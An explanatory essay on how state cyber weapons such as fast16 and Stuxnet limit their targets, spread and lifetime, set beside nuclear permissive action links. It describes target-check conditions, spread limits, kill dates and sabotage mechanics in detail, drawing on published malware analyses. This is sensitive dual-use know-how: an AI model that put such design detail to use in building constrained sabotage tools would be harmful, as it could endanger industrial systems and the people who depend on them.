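# Built-in targeting constraints and expiry dates in state cyber weapons

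## What a lock on a cyber weapon would have to do

A cyber weapon is a program that a state places on another party's computers to damage something or to spy. Ordinary malicious software tends to do its work wherever it lands, but some state tools contain limits in their code, such as a test for the intended machine or a date after which the program stops. Stuxnet, the best-known case, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and had both limits. Such limits matter because a program written for one plant can end up on computers its developers never thought about, and whoever finds a copy there can study it and perhaps use it.

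Since the 1960s, nuclear weapons have had locks, called permissive action links (PALs), that prevent arming until someone enters an authorised code. Whether software could have an equivalent depends on the lock's purpose. Preventing a weapon from hitting the wrong target is a different requirement from preventing others from using it, and a mechanism that meets one may not help with the other.

### The parts of a tool

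To stop the pumps at one military fuel depot in a rival country with a cyberattack, a state would need a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* lists these as the requirements for any successful attack. It was written by an American expert committee that had no specific information on real US capabilities. The committee compares an attack to breaking into a file cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that can be picked. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is much harder if the cabinet is on the International Space Station than if it is in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does with the papers inside.

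For the depot, the state needs an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to gain entry or control. If the vendor has not yet patched the flaw, this is a zero-day exploit, and defenders have no fix to install. The exploit can still work after the vendor releases a patch. The National Academies point out that administrators sometimes put off installing a fix because it might break a program they depend on.

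The tool may also need a propagation component, which copies it from one computer to another, because the attackers may be unable to reach the target machine directly. It needs a payload to do the intended damage or spying. Here the payload has to affect the depot's programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery such as motors and valves.

Suppose the depot has an air gap, meaning that no network connection links its control system to the internet. An attacker can then use what the National Academies call close access, where an agent or a supplier installs something on site or tampers with equipment before delivery. Otherwise, the tool has to spread through nearby offices until somebody carries it across the gap on a portable drive.

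The air gap also cuts operators off from their own tool. On a connected network, an infected machine can contact a command-and-control server, a computer from which operators send orders or updates. The operators can see what they have reached and decide whether to continue. Behind an air gap they can't, so the developers have to decide in advance where and when the program will act, and write those conditions into it. This is probably the best practical reason for building in constraints. A tool that an agent installs by hand on a single machine needs them much less.

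Two of the committee's other observations matter once a tool gets loose. First, spying and attack differ technically only in the payload, so the same exploit can serve either, and a victim who finds an intruder may not be able to tell which was intended. Second, most of the cost of a cyber weapon is in research and development, whereas most of the cost of bombs and missiles is in procurement. The makers of the depot tool can therefore copy it for almost nothing, and so can anyone who steals or finds it, without having paid to develop it.

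### Four questions

A constraint on the depot tool could answer any of these:

1. Where may it act? A **target check** is a test in the code that must find a given configuration before the payload acts.
2. Until when? An **expiry date**, often called a kill date, is a date in the code after which the program stops spreading or running.
3. On whose order? An **activation key** is a secret held by the operator, without which a planted tool does nothing.
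4. Can someone else reuse it, whole or in parts?

A target check for the depot might look for a certain model of PLC and for exactly as many pumps as the depot has. The attacker has to gather much of this information anyway. The National Academies stress that small configuration details can change the outcome of a cyberattack, and that cyberattacks usually require more intelligence than attacks with conventional weapons. But the check restrains only the payload, so the tool can still copy itself onto thousands of unrelated computers and sit there harmlessly. The owners of those computers then have to remove it, and they can examine the copies they find.

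An expiry date limits how long a cyber weapon stays active. It relies on the infected machine's clock and places no limits on the weapon before that date, and the weapon's files may well stay on the disk afterwards.

An activation key lets an operator decide late in an operation whether the tool should act. A target check applies a judgement its developers made when they wrote the code. If a targeted depot later starts supplying a civilian hospital, its PLCs and pumps are still the same and the check still passes, but an operator who holds a key can withhold it. However, the key has to reach the tool, and an air gap makes that as hard as delivering any other command.

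Reuse is harder to prevent, because a target check and an expiry date are instructions in a file. They constrain only the released version, and someone who has the file and understands it can write a different version or keep only the exploit. Encryption can partly prevent this. In environmental keying, developers encrypt the payload with a key computed from features of the target machine, so that it can be decrypted only there. This limits where the payload can run and keeps other people who find the tool from reading it. It cannot hide code that has to run before the tool reaches its target, usually the exploit and the propagation code. An activation key can in principle protect a payload in the same way, although whether a secret key amounts to a coded lock has to be judged from the tools that have used one.

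### How the United States came to lock its warheads

In the 1950s the United States deployed nuclear weapons across Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion, and allied forces were to deliver many of them. Under American law only the president could decide to use them, but control was looser in practice. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* describes a 1960 tour of European bases by a congressional delegation and Harold Agnew, the science adviser to NATO's supreme commander. At one air base, almost certainly in West Germany, Agnew saw little evidence of the strict American control that Congress expected.

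Engineers were already working on the problem. An October 1961 report from Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for much of the engineering around the warhead, recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a nuclear weapon alone (National Security Archive, 2022). President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, went further and halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way (National Security Archive, 2022).

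The order came on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to fitting the devices to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. Attached was a memorandum by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and it is still a useful document for anyone thinking about locks, because Wiesner began by asking what the lock was for. He listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

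- stopping a single deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat;
- making sure that a weapon would be useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against the deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. But he wrote that full protection against seizure would not be possible until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

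In 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, at a total cost of about $23 million and with completion expected in August 1964. The National Security Council issued its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* in March 1963, but progress was slow. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a talk by a computer security researcher who pieced the history together from open sources, reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

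Part of the reason was that the armed forces disliked the idea. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail in wartime. According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front line, since the Soviets would gain less by capturing them. The lock therefore made its owner willing to spread the weapons more widely, and a state that trusted the lock on a cyber tool might reason in the same way.

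### How the lock works

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device that prevents a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. In the simple versions of 1962, bombs for aircraft and warheads for the longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. For certain bombs that could not easily take this lock, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb could not arm. The plug would be kept in a safe built to destroy its contents.

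The important feature was that the weapon was kept separate from the number needed to unlock it. Wiesner's memorandum to the White House left open which level of command should hold the number. A higher headquarters could keep it and transmit it with the order to fire. If necessary, headquarters could also give it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the same readiness and lack of control as before.

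The lock is only as good as the handling of the code, although the story people often use to illustrate this is a poor example. The story is that the launch code for American land-based missiles was 00000000 for years. The Air Force has disputed it, and Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that it concerns controls on launching the missile, while a PAL is part of the warhead itself.

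Recent PAL codes have six or twelve digits, according to Bellovin, which is short by the standards of computer security. A machine that tried one code every second could try all million six-digit codes in under twelve days. The weapon prevents this by permanently disabling itself after too many wrong entries. If it allowed ten guesses (an illustrative number), a thief guessing at random would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit code and a one in 100 billion chance of finding a twelve-digit one. Because the security comes mostly from the limit on tries, the codes can be short enough to enter by hand.

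Tamper protection is meant to stop a thief from bypassing the keypad and going for the wiring. Some American weapons have an active protection system which, as the Department of Defense describes it, senses an attempt to get at critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A separate command disablement system lets the people guarding a weapon ruin it on purpose. Not every weapon has these systems. Bellovin infers from the published literature that PALs are designed to keep the vital secret outside the device, so taking the device apart does not reveal how to arm the weapon. He says he knows nothing definite about the internal workings, but he judges that people could bypass early PALs with difficulty and apparently cannot bypass the newest type.

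The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the modest claim that coded controls can "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. A delay is very useful if soldiers are on their way to take the weapon back.

A PAL addresses the question "on whose order?" It does not restrict where the weapon may explode, and its definition includes no expiry date. Combined with limited tries and tamper protection, it also does much to prevent reuse, the aim Wiesner thought hardest to achieve.

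The closest equivalent to a target check is a different component, the trajectory sensor. It keeps the arming circuit open until the weapon has gone through the accelerations and other conditions that its delivery system should produce. This confirms only that the weapon has made the right kind of journey, so a missile aimed at the wrong city would pass. In modern American warheads, two independent switches have to close, each on its own signal. The Department of Defense requires that a person enter the signal expressing human intent, and forbids storing it in the weapon. The trajectory signal, however, is frequently stored on board, and Bellovin notes that its pattern is not even classified. That is acceptable because the switches guard against accidents, such as lightning strikes, rather than deliberate misuse. Similarly, a target check written in plain code can be excellent protection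 against a mistake but offers very little against a person who wants to defeat it.

### One warhead, many copies

All of these devices belong to a larger system that includes guards, fences and a rule that two people must be present. The Department of Defense bases the physical security of nuclear weapons on denying unauthorised access and, if that fails, doing whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Both principles make sense because a warhead is one object in one place. Its owners can notice if it goes missing, and the thief no longer has it once they get it back. Limited tries and self-destruction also depend on this, since a thief who ruins the warhead has no other copy to work on.

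Unlike a warhead, a program can be copied perfectly by anyone who holds it, and a theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out. A warhead also destroys its own lock when it detonates, whereas a cyber tool has to reach the opponent's computers to work, and it carries its target check, expiry date and any lock with it. If the people at the depot find the tool, they can make as many copies as they like and study them for as long as they like.

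## 2005–2009: fast16 and the first Stuxnet, two tools that spread little

fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5, the earliest known version of Stuxnet, are sabotage tools from the mid-2000s that could spread only in limited ways. A program that spreads little gives outsiders few chances to find and analyze it. fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations, and Stuxnet 0.5 closed valves in a uranium enrichment plant. Both had detailed target checks, and copies of both had been uploaded to public malware-scanning services years before anyone understood them.

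### The conditions in fast16

The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of the tool, *fast16*, in April 2026. It found compile dates of 19 July and 30 August 2005 in the tool's two main parts. One part is a carrier, which installs the tool and copies it to other computers. The other is the payload, a driver that alters certain programs as Windows reads them from disk.

A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of those programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which simulate how materials behave in violent events. Carmakers use LS-DYNA for crash tests, and weapons designers can use it to model explosions, so the payload had to distinguish between them.

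The driver first checks the program file. It ignores everything except programs built with Intel's compiler, and compares those with 101 patterns, each a short sequence of machine instructions. Symantec sorts the patterns into nine or ten groups, each matching one build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. If an engineer at a car company used one of those builds, the program would pass this check.

fast16 next checks the kind of simulation, which rules out an ordinary crash test. Users of these programs choose an equation of state for a material, a formula that relates its pressure to its density. In LS-DYNA, fast16 acts only if the user has chosen one of three equations for high explosives. In AUTODYN, it accepts two equations for explosives and one for an ideal gas.

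The tampering also cannot begin until the simulated explosion is well under way, when some quantity that Symantec does not name has reached five times its initial value. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April 2026, found the same factor of five but could not establish whether it applied to pressure, time or something else.

Finally, the simulated material has to reach a density of 30 g/cm³. Uranium metal is normally about 19 g/cm³ and, according to Symantec, can reach 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze the core. A mining company's simulated blast might meet all the earlier conditions, but it would never compress rock or steel that far.

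Reversemode's analysis, published before anyone had confirmed the target, gives this reading some independent support. It lists 19, 48 and 60 among the constants in the payload's configuration but does not specify their unit. If they are densities, 19 is roughly the density of uncompressed uranium, and 48 and 60 match figures that Symantec later published.

The patterns for recognising the target program were looser than the other conditions. SentinelOne originally named three candidate targets because the patterns matched files from LS-DYNA, from PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings, and from MOHID, a Portuguese model of coastal waters. Its July 2026 follow-up, *Sol Searching*, treats the PKPM and MOHID matches as accidents. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the follow-up, the patterns produced a meaningful sequence of changes in LS-DYNA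 and only haphazard fragments in the other two. On a computer with PKPM, fast16 might therefore have altered parts of a program that was not its target, and nobody has described what that would have done.

None of the published conditions identifies a country or a laboratory. An allied weapons laboratory running the same build and the same kind of simulation would have met all of them. If anything kept fast16 out of such a laboratory, it was the limits on how it spread.

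### An error of ten per cent

Once the density passes 30 g/cm³, the payload scales down the stress values that LS-DYNA calculates, which for strongly compressed uranium amount to its pressure. It does so gradually. The developers fixed an end point of 1% of the true value at 60 g/cm³ and drew a straight line to it, so at a density ρ the program reports this share of the true stress:

100% − 99% × (ρ − 30) / 30

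At 33 g/cm³, the fraction (ρ − 30) / 30 is one tenth, so the reduction is 9.9% and LS-DYNA outputs about 90% of the true value. The 60 g/cm³ figure only sets the slope, so the simulation doesn't have to reach that density.

For AUTODYN the slope varies with the build. Symantec gives four sets of end points, and the same arithmetic produces the last column here.

| Program | End of the slope (g/cm³) | Share of true value there | Share of true value at 33 g/cm³ |
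|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 85% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 73% |

Another, much cruder routine in the payload cuts the output to 10% of normal and keeps it there if an input value lies between 30 and 65.

The 90% figure is also a simplification, because a simulation advances in small steps and the stress at one step affects how the material moves in the next. If the simulated uranium pushes back with less force than it should, it will probably compress further in the simulation. That would explain why a run to 33 g/cm³ in Symantec's own testing showed more compression than was real.

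### What the engineers saw

Analysts disagree about what the victims saw. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a May 2026 Zero Day article by the journalist Kim Zetter, draws on Symantec's analysts and on David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security. In this account, the engineers saw a pressure too low for the core to become supercritical, the state in which a chain reaction grows. They would have concluded that a sound design had failed, and wasted time and money trying to fix it. Albright thinks a reduction of 1% to 5% would not have looked unusual on a graph. He also highly doubts that the false results ever reached real hardware.

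But on the LS-DYNA slope, the pressure reduction exceeds 5% at about 31.5 g/cm³, just above the threshold. On the steepest AUTODYN slope, it exceeds a quarter by 33 g/cm³. The engineers had no true value to compare with, so a smooth shortfall might still have gone unnoticed. Symantec is less confident about this in its written report than Albright is. It warns that an expert could have noticed inconsistencies, since the payload changed single output values on which other values depend. Symantec also does not settle how the results misled people. The simulation may have shown failure where the weapon would have worked, success where it would have failed, or just strange numbers.

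The engineers may have noticed something wrong. The developers appear to have added patterns for an old version of the simulation software after covering a newer one, perhaps because a user who distrusted the new version had gone back to the old one. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and it holds only if the order of the groups in the code is the order in which the developers wrote them. If it is, the developers may have had a steady supply of intelligence about which version the engineers were running, as Zero Day points out. They would have needed it, because a target check tied to exact builds stops working whenever the user installs a different one.

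Before Symantec's report, Reversemode had guessed that the payload's purpose was to distort data on a material's strength, so that engineers would trust a part that was going to break. The density threshold makes this less likely. The safest conclusion is that fast16 made the simulations unreliable, which would have delayed the work regardless of the direction of the errors.

### Staying on the local network

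fast16 had to spread to some extent for the sabotage to last. An engineer who doubted a result could run the same simulation on another computer. SentinelOne points out that infecting the other machines on the network made it less likely that a second run would give a different answer.

Before each copy, the carrier looks up the network address of the next machine and tests it in two ways:

- The address must lie in a private range, one of the blocks that organisations use internally and that the public internet does not carry traffic to. Symantec lists addresses beginning with 10, 172.16 and 192.168.
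- The address must satisfy a same-subnet rule. A subnet is a group of addresses that a computer treats as its immediate neighbours.

Together these stop the carrier from spreading over the internet to an unrelated company the way many worms of the period did. Symantec concludes that the developers designed fast16 to spread within a target network but not beyond it.

Both tests are relative to the machine that runs them, however, and offices all over the world use the same private address ranges. If someone plugged an infected laptop into another company's network, the machines around it would presumably pass both tests. Whether they became infected would then depend mostly on their passwords, because the carrier used no exploit to spread and relied on weak or default administrator passwords on Windows 2000 and XP. The tests strongly limit spread over long-distance connections but do little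 when people carry infected computers to other networks. The published analyses describe no copying through USB drives, which would have made such accidents far more common.

SentinelOne also found that the address ranges are part of a configuration that the carrier prepares when it starts, so the operators could probably have widened them without rewriting the rest of the tool.

Another check also reduced the spread. The carrier looks for traces of 18 security products, mostly firewalls, and does not install itself if it finds one, unless its operators override the check. SentinelOne interprets this as a way to avoid detection and thinks the list reflects the products the operators expected to find on their targets' networks. The check does not depend on who owns the computer, so it would keep the carrier off a weapons designer's machine that had a listed firewall but not off an unprotected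 machine in the accounts office next door.

### No known expiry date

Nobody has reported an expiry date in fast16. According to SentinelOne, the carrier keeps looking for new machines, with pauses, until it meets "a failure threshold or external kill condition". SentinelOne does not explain the external condition. Symantec describes the same repeating cycle and mentions no date. However, researchers have found only one version of the tool, and other versions may have had an expiry date.

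Even without an expiry date, fast16 went out of date. Its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, and the developers had to write new patterns for each new build of the simulation software. A tool with such a narrow target check loses its target fairly soon if nobody maintains it, which may be why the developers saw no need for an expiry date. But the carrier is separate from the driver, so losing the target would not by itself have stopped the carrier from copying itself to more machines.

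### How fast16 came to light

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leak included a list of driver names that NSA operators could use to identify other tools they might find on a computer, and to decide whether to regard them as friendly or pull back. Next to the name fast16 was the comment "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include a copy of fast16 itself.

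Someone uploaded the copy to VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many antivirus engines. Zero Day dates the upload to October 2017, while SentinelOne says only that it happened nearly a decade ago. Zetter speculates that the uploader may have belonged to the Shadow Brokers, who had a large collection of NSA tools. When SentinelOne published its analysis, only one of VirusTotal's engines flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

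Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the file in 2019, while the company was searching for early Windows malware that contained Lua, a small scripting language that several later spying tools also used. The file contained a leftover reference to a folder named fast16 on the developers' computer, which tied it to the NSA list. Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk then failed for years to work out what the program did, until they turned to AI models.

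Working alone, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three other models got about as far as most human analysts had at first, and mistook the driver for a rootkit, a program that hides other malicious software. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much more useful as assistants. According to Red Sky Alliance's repost, they reduced three weeks of dedicated work by Kamluk to eight to ten hours that a less experienced analyst could manage. By July 2026 a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed all eight stages of a test that SentinelOne built from the same investigation, although human reviewers still had to step in at important points.

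fast16 had no lock to keep strangers from studying it, but it was so hard to understand that its purpose stayed hidden for more than eight years after the upload. That difficulty was never a reliable protection against reuse, and AI assistance weakens that protection.

### Whose tool, and against whom

The comment in the NSA list is the best evidence of who made fast16. It suggests that the agency knew the tool and did not regard it as hostile. Zero Day infers that the United States, Israel or another ally built it. *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. SentinelOne found signs of old Unix programming habits, which it associates with government or military work. It infers that a well-funded programme built the tool but does not name a country.

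Antiy, a Chinese security company, treats SentinelOne's publication itself as psychological warfare, intended to show off cyber capabilities. The findings about the code do not depend on why SentinelOne published them.

Most analysts think the target was Iran. Albright bases this on the timing, the access the developers must have had, and the focus on uranium. He also says academic publications show people in Iran using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in those years. In the article that quotes him, the experts are "certain" that it was Iran, but Albright does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

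The dates only slightly weaken the theory that fast16 was aimed at Iran. An American intelligence assessment of 2007 held that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the compile dates in fast16. But Albright notes that intelligence agencies thought the Iranian programme was active while the developers were writing fast16, and a government would have acted on that belief. Intelligence agencies in Israel and Germany have long insisted that the work resumed in 2005, and Albright believes that it did, on a much smaller scale and only as computer simulation.

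### Stuxnet 0.5 and the labels at Natanz

The target of Stuxnet 0.5 is much less uncertain, because the malware's target check amounts to a description of one plant. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructs the check in detail. Centrifuges at Natanz in Iran enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. They are grouped into cascades of 164, connected in 15 stages, and the attack code was written for the Siemens PLCs that control the valves.

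Engineers program these PLCs with Siemens software called Step 7, and they give every valve and sensor a label. Stuxnet 0.5 read the labels. The report's example is PV-A21-8-160, a valve in module A21, cascade 8, that belongs to centrifuge 160. For the payload to act, the project had to fit a long list of expectations, including these:

- The PLC was a Siemens 417, a particular model.
- The module name was between A21 and A28. Public descriptions of Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28.
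- The cascade had a letter from A to R or a number from 00 to 18.
- Where a label gave a stage, it was between 1 and 15, and no stage had more centrifuges than expected. The limits run from 2 in the first stage up to 24 in the tenth and down to 4 in the last, and they add up to 164.
- Each cascade had 163 or 164 centrifuge valves.

A chemical plant with the same PLC would fail the check on module names, and another enrichment plant would fail if its cascades were a different size. The code then scored the matching cascades and chose the top six out of a possible 18.

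The first Stuxnet also repeated the whole procedure every time an engineer loaded a new program onto the PLC, to make sure that the plant still had the expected layout. This was better than checking once because it could detect later changes in the equipment. It could not detect a change in what the plant was for, which was the problem with the fuel depot that starts to supply a hospital.

### Waiting for the steady state

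A matching plant did not set off the attack immediately. The code on the PLC first waited for the plant to settle into normal running, which could take about 30 days. Several things had to be true together:

- The auxiliary valves, which control the flow into and out of the stages, had not moved for 300 successive readings.
- Every cascade had either been running for at least three days or was shut down.
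- One cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days, which is an average of 16.5 days across 18 cascades.
- Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened in the last two days.
- Most of the pressure readings were within the expected range.

These conditions make the target check stricter, because a test bench with the right labels would not pass unless somebody ran it like a working plant for weeks. But the wait was probably meant more to increase damage than to restrain the attack, since closing valves does the most harm when gas is flowing through full cascades.

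The code then recorded 21 readings, one second apart, to replay during the attack and hide it from the plant's technicians. According to the report, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade but left all the valves open in the stage where gas enters. This trapped the gas, and the developers expected the pressure to reach five times its normal level.

### Project files and two stop dates

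Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, both on the computer's own disk and on any removable drive plugged into it. It then depended on people to pass the files on, for example by email. It exploited a flaw in Step 7 but none in Windows, whereas later versions exploited Windows flaws and spread much more aggressively.

The infection therefore travelled among people who program Siemens controllers. This route works well across an air gap, because the engineers who service a plant carry controller files into it. But it is imprecise, because a contractor with two customers could infect both, and only the target check would then protect the one that was not the target.

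The operators had little control over a copy after releasing it. They ran four servers disguised with the front page of an invented internet advertising agency, which could send updates but not detailed commands. Infected machines could also pass updates to each other, so one updated copy on a USB drive could reach every infected machine on an isolated network. McDonald and colleagues explain that the tool had to work without supervision because its final target probably had no internet connection.

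They also built in two stop dates. After 11 January 2009 the tool would no longer contact its servers, and after 4 July 2009 it would no longer spread. McDonald and colleagues note that this order is odd but do not explain it. For almost six months, copies could still infect new computers, but the operators could not send them anything new through the servers. A developer who mainly wanted to keep the tool under control would probably have chosen the opposite order.

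The developers may have timed a new version of Stuxnet to replace the old one at the July date. They had chosen that date by November 2007, since the copy from that month contains it. The next version that researchers have recovered, Stuxnet 1.001, has a compile date of 22 June 2009, 12 days before the July date.

As the report describes them, the two dates stopped the tool from communicating and spreading but did not switch off the payload. A PLC that already held the attack code would presumably have continued to run it after July 2009.

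### A copy in 2007, an explanation in 2013

Someone whom the report does not identify submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. According to Zero Day, a Dutch agent had secretly installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran that same autumn, so outsiders had a copy at about the time the operation began. Even a tool that spreads only through specialised engineering files can quickly reach outsiders. Stuxnet 0.5 still avoided attention. Symantec first reported on Stuxnet in 2010, after a later version had spread widely, and clues in that version's code suggested that there had been others.

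The dates have also led to disagreement about which tool came first. SentinelOne says fast16 is at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is true only if Stuxnet is dated from the versions that became public in 2010. The operators registered server addresses for Stuxnet 0.5 in November 2005, about two months after the later of the two compile dates in fast16. Zero Day therefore suggests that the tools may have been parallel parts of one campaign by the United States and its allies against Iran's nuclear programme. That is plausible, but it assumes that Iran was fast16's target.

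Nobody knows whether Stuxnet 0.5 damaged any centrifuges. McDonald and colleagues take later changes to both the method of attack and the way the tool spread as a sign that it had not fully achieved the developers' goals. It may have had too few paths to the right computers, or the valve attack itself may have failed, but the evidence does not show which.

Both stop dates had passed more than three years before the report came out in 2013. The analysts still recovered the labels, the valve counts and the whole attack sequence from a copy that would no longer spread.

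## 2009–2012: the Stuxnet that spread, its checks and its expiry date

In June 2009, twelve days before Stuxnet 0.5 was due to stop spreading, its developers compiled a version that changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz instead of closing their valves. The new version could also copy itself between Windows computers without relying on engineers to exchange project files. Fifteen months later it was on about 100,000 computers. The payload had a strict target check, but the limits on the program's spread were much looser, and that spread exposed the operation.

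The February 2011 edition of Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes three versions of the new code, compiled in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010.

### What the payload had to find

Stuxnet could do nothing to a centrifuge until it reached a Windows computer that engineers used to program Siemens PLCs. There it inserted itself between the programming software and the PLC. Every 15 minutes it looked for a PLC that met three conditions, in this order:

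1. The PLC was a Siemens 315-2, a less powerful model than the 417 that Stuxnet 0.5 attacked.
2. Its configuration included a CP 342-5, a communications module that connects the PLC to machinery over a standard industrial network called Profibus.
3. The configuration listed at least 33 frequency converters from either or both of two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. A frequency converter controls the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its power supply.

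If all three checks passed, Stuxnet loaded its attack code onto the PLC. It had two nearly identical sets of this code and chose between them based on which company had made more of the converters. The fourth check then ran on the PLC itself and required the motors to be running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz.

The first two conditions exclude little, because many factories own this Siemens equipment. The third is much narrower. Symantec noted in a blog post about the converters that some of them may not even be on sale in certain countries. The number of converters required also narrows the target. In the layout the code was written for, each communications module serves 31 converters and a PLC has up to six modules, so a plant needs at least two modules to reach 33.

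The speed condition excludes most of the remaining systems. The pumps at an ordinary fuel depot run at about 50 or 60 Hz, so the depot would fail the check even if all its converters came from Tehran. The United States controls the export of efficient converters that run above 600 Hz, because enrichment plants can use them. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the design speed of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge as 1,064 or 1,065 Hz. Iran often ran it at 1,007 Hz so that fewer would break, and both speeds are well within the window.

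Still, any other enrichment plant with the same controllers, converters and speeds would have passed these checks. Stuxnet 0.5 had been more specific, looking for the labels of particular modules and cascades.

### Thirteen days of counting

The attack code did not act as soon as it saw the right speed. Once a minute it counted the converters' reports that were within the range, up to a maximum of 60, and added them to a running total. The total started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the full 60 events a minute, the wait is

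(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 = 18,532.8 minutes,

which is about 12.9 days. (Symantec prints 12.8, apparently without rounding up.) After an attack the total went back to zero, so later waits were longer: 2,299,104 / 60 is 38,318 minutes, or 26.6 days.

The cap of 60 keeps a large plant from reaching the threshold too quickly. Without it, six full modules, with 186 converters, could have reached the threshold in just over four days. A small plant with the minimum of 33 converters would presumably have taken longer, 23.4 days if each converter added one event a minute.

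When the total reached the threshold, the code waited another two hours and then commanded the motors to speed up to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. After the next wait, of nearly four weeks, it slowed them towards 2 Hz for 50 minutes and then brought them back to 1,064 Hz. The two attacks then alternated. Meanwhile, operators in the control room saw normal frequencies that the code had recorded earlier.

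Once one PLC finished the count, the Windows part of Stuxnet made the other infected PLCs on the same network start immediately. The wait therefore served as a single check for all the PLCs that the plant was in regular operation. It could have kept the payload from acting on a test bench or on a line that engineers had just switched on. It also made the cause hard to find, since a centrifuge might break weeks after anybody had touched the control system.

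### The limits on copying

The new versions had many more ways to spread than Stuxnet 0.5. Like that version, they spread in Step 7 project files, but they also used USB sticks, shared network folders, two flaws in Windows networking, and a Siemens database with a fixed password. The March 2010 version added a zero-day exploit that ran the worm as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected stick.

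The developers set a few limits on the worm's spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after it had infected three computers. An infected computer stopped copying the worm to sticks 21 days after it was infected. The installer exited if it found a certain value in the computer's Windows settings, which Symantec interprets as a sign of an existing infection or a "do not infect" marker. It also exited if the date was later than 24 June 2012.

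The marker has attracted attention because its digits also form the date 9 May 1979, when a firing squad in Tehran executed the Jewish businessman Habib Elghanian. Symantec warns against drawing conclusions from this, since attackers would want to implicate somebody else. If the marker meant "do not infect", it protected only people who knew about it, presumably the developers and their colleagues. A factory in India could not have used it until analysts published it.

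A limit of three infections per USB stick does not contain an outbreak, because an outbreak dies out only if each infection leads on average to fewer than one new infection. If every infected computer infects one stick and every stick infects three computers, the first computer leads to three, those three lead to nine, and the tenth generation has 59,049. The worm could spread faster in a busy office, because one computer could infect several sticks in its 21 days, and the 21 days began again on each new machine. The network routes had no limit on the number of infections.

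The limit may have slowed the worm somewhat. In the infection records that Symantec reconstructed, many computers passed the worm to just one other. But the analysts thought this was mostly because they had recovered only a fraction of the copies.

### What stopped on 24 June 2012

Stuxnet had several stop dates, and each applied to something different.

| Date on the computer's clock | What stopped |
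|---|---|
| 21 days after infection | Copying from that computer to USB sticks |
| 1 June 2011 | Use of a flaw in the Windows print service |
| 24 June 2012 | Installation on new computers, and copying to USB sticks |
| 1 January 2030 | Use of an older flaw in Windows file sharing |

*The Day The Stuxnet Died*, a post on the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, gives 24 June 2012 as the day the worm stopped infecting USB sticks. Symantec found the same date in the installer, which checked it twice. The installer's check is more important because the worm's other routes also ended in the installer. After June 2012, an infected office computer could still send copies to neighbouring computers through the older Windows flaw, but the copies would have exited without installing on any computer with a correct clock.

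Almost everything else stayed in place. A computer that was infected in 2010 and never cleaned was still infected in July 2012, with all the worm's files on its disk. Stuxnet had a routine that deleted its own files, but Symantec does not describe the date as triggering it. The analysts also did not report any calendar date in the code on the PLC. If a plant still had the attack code and still matched the target configuration, the attacks would presumably have kept alternating about every four weeks.

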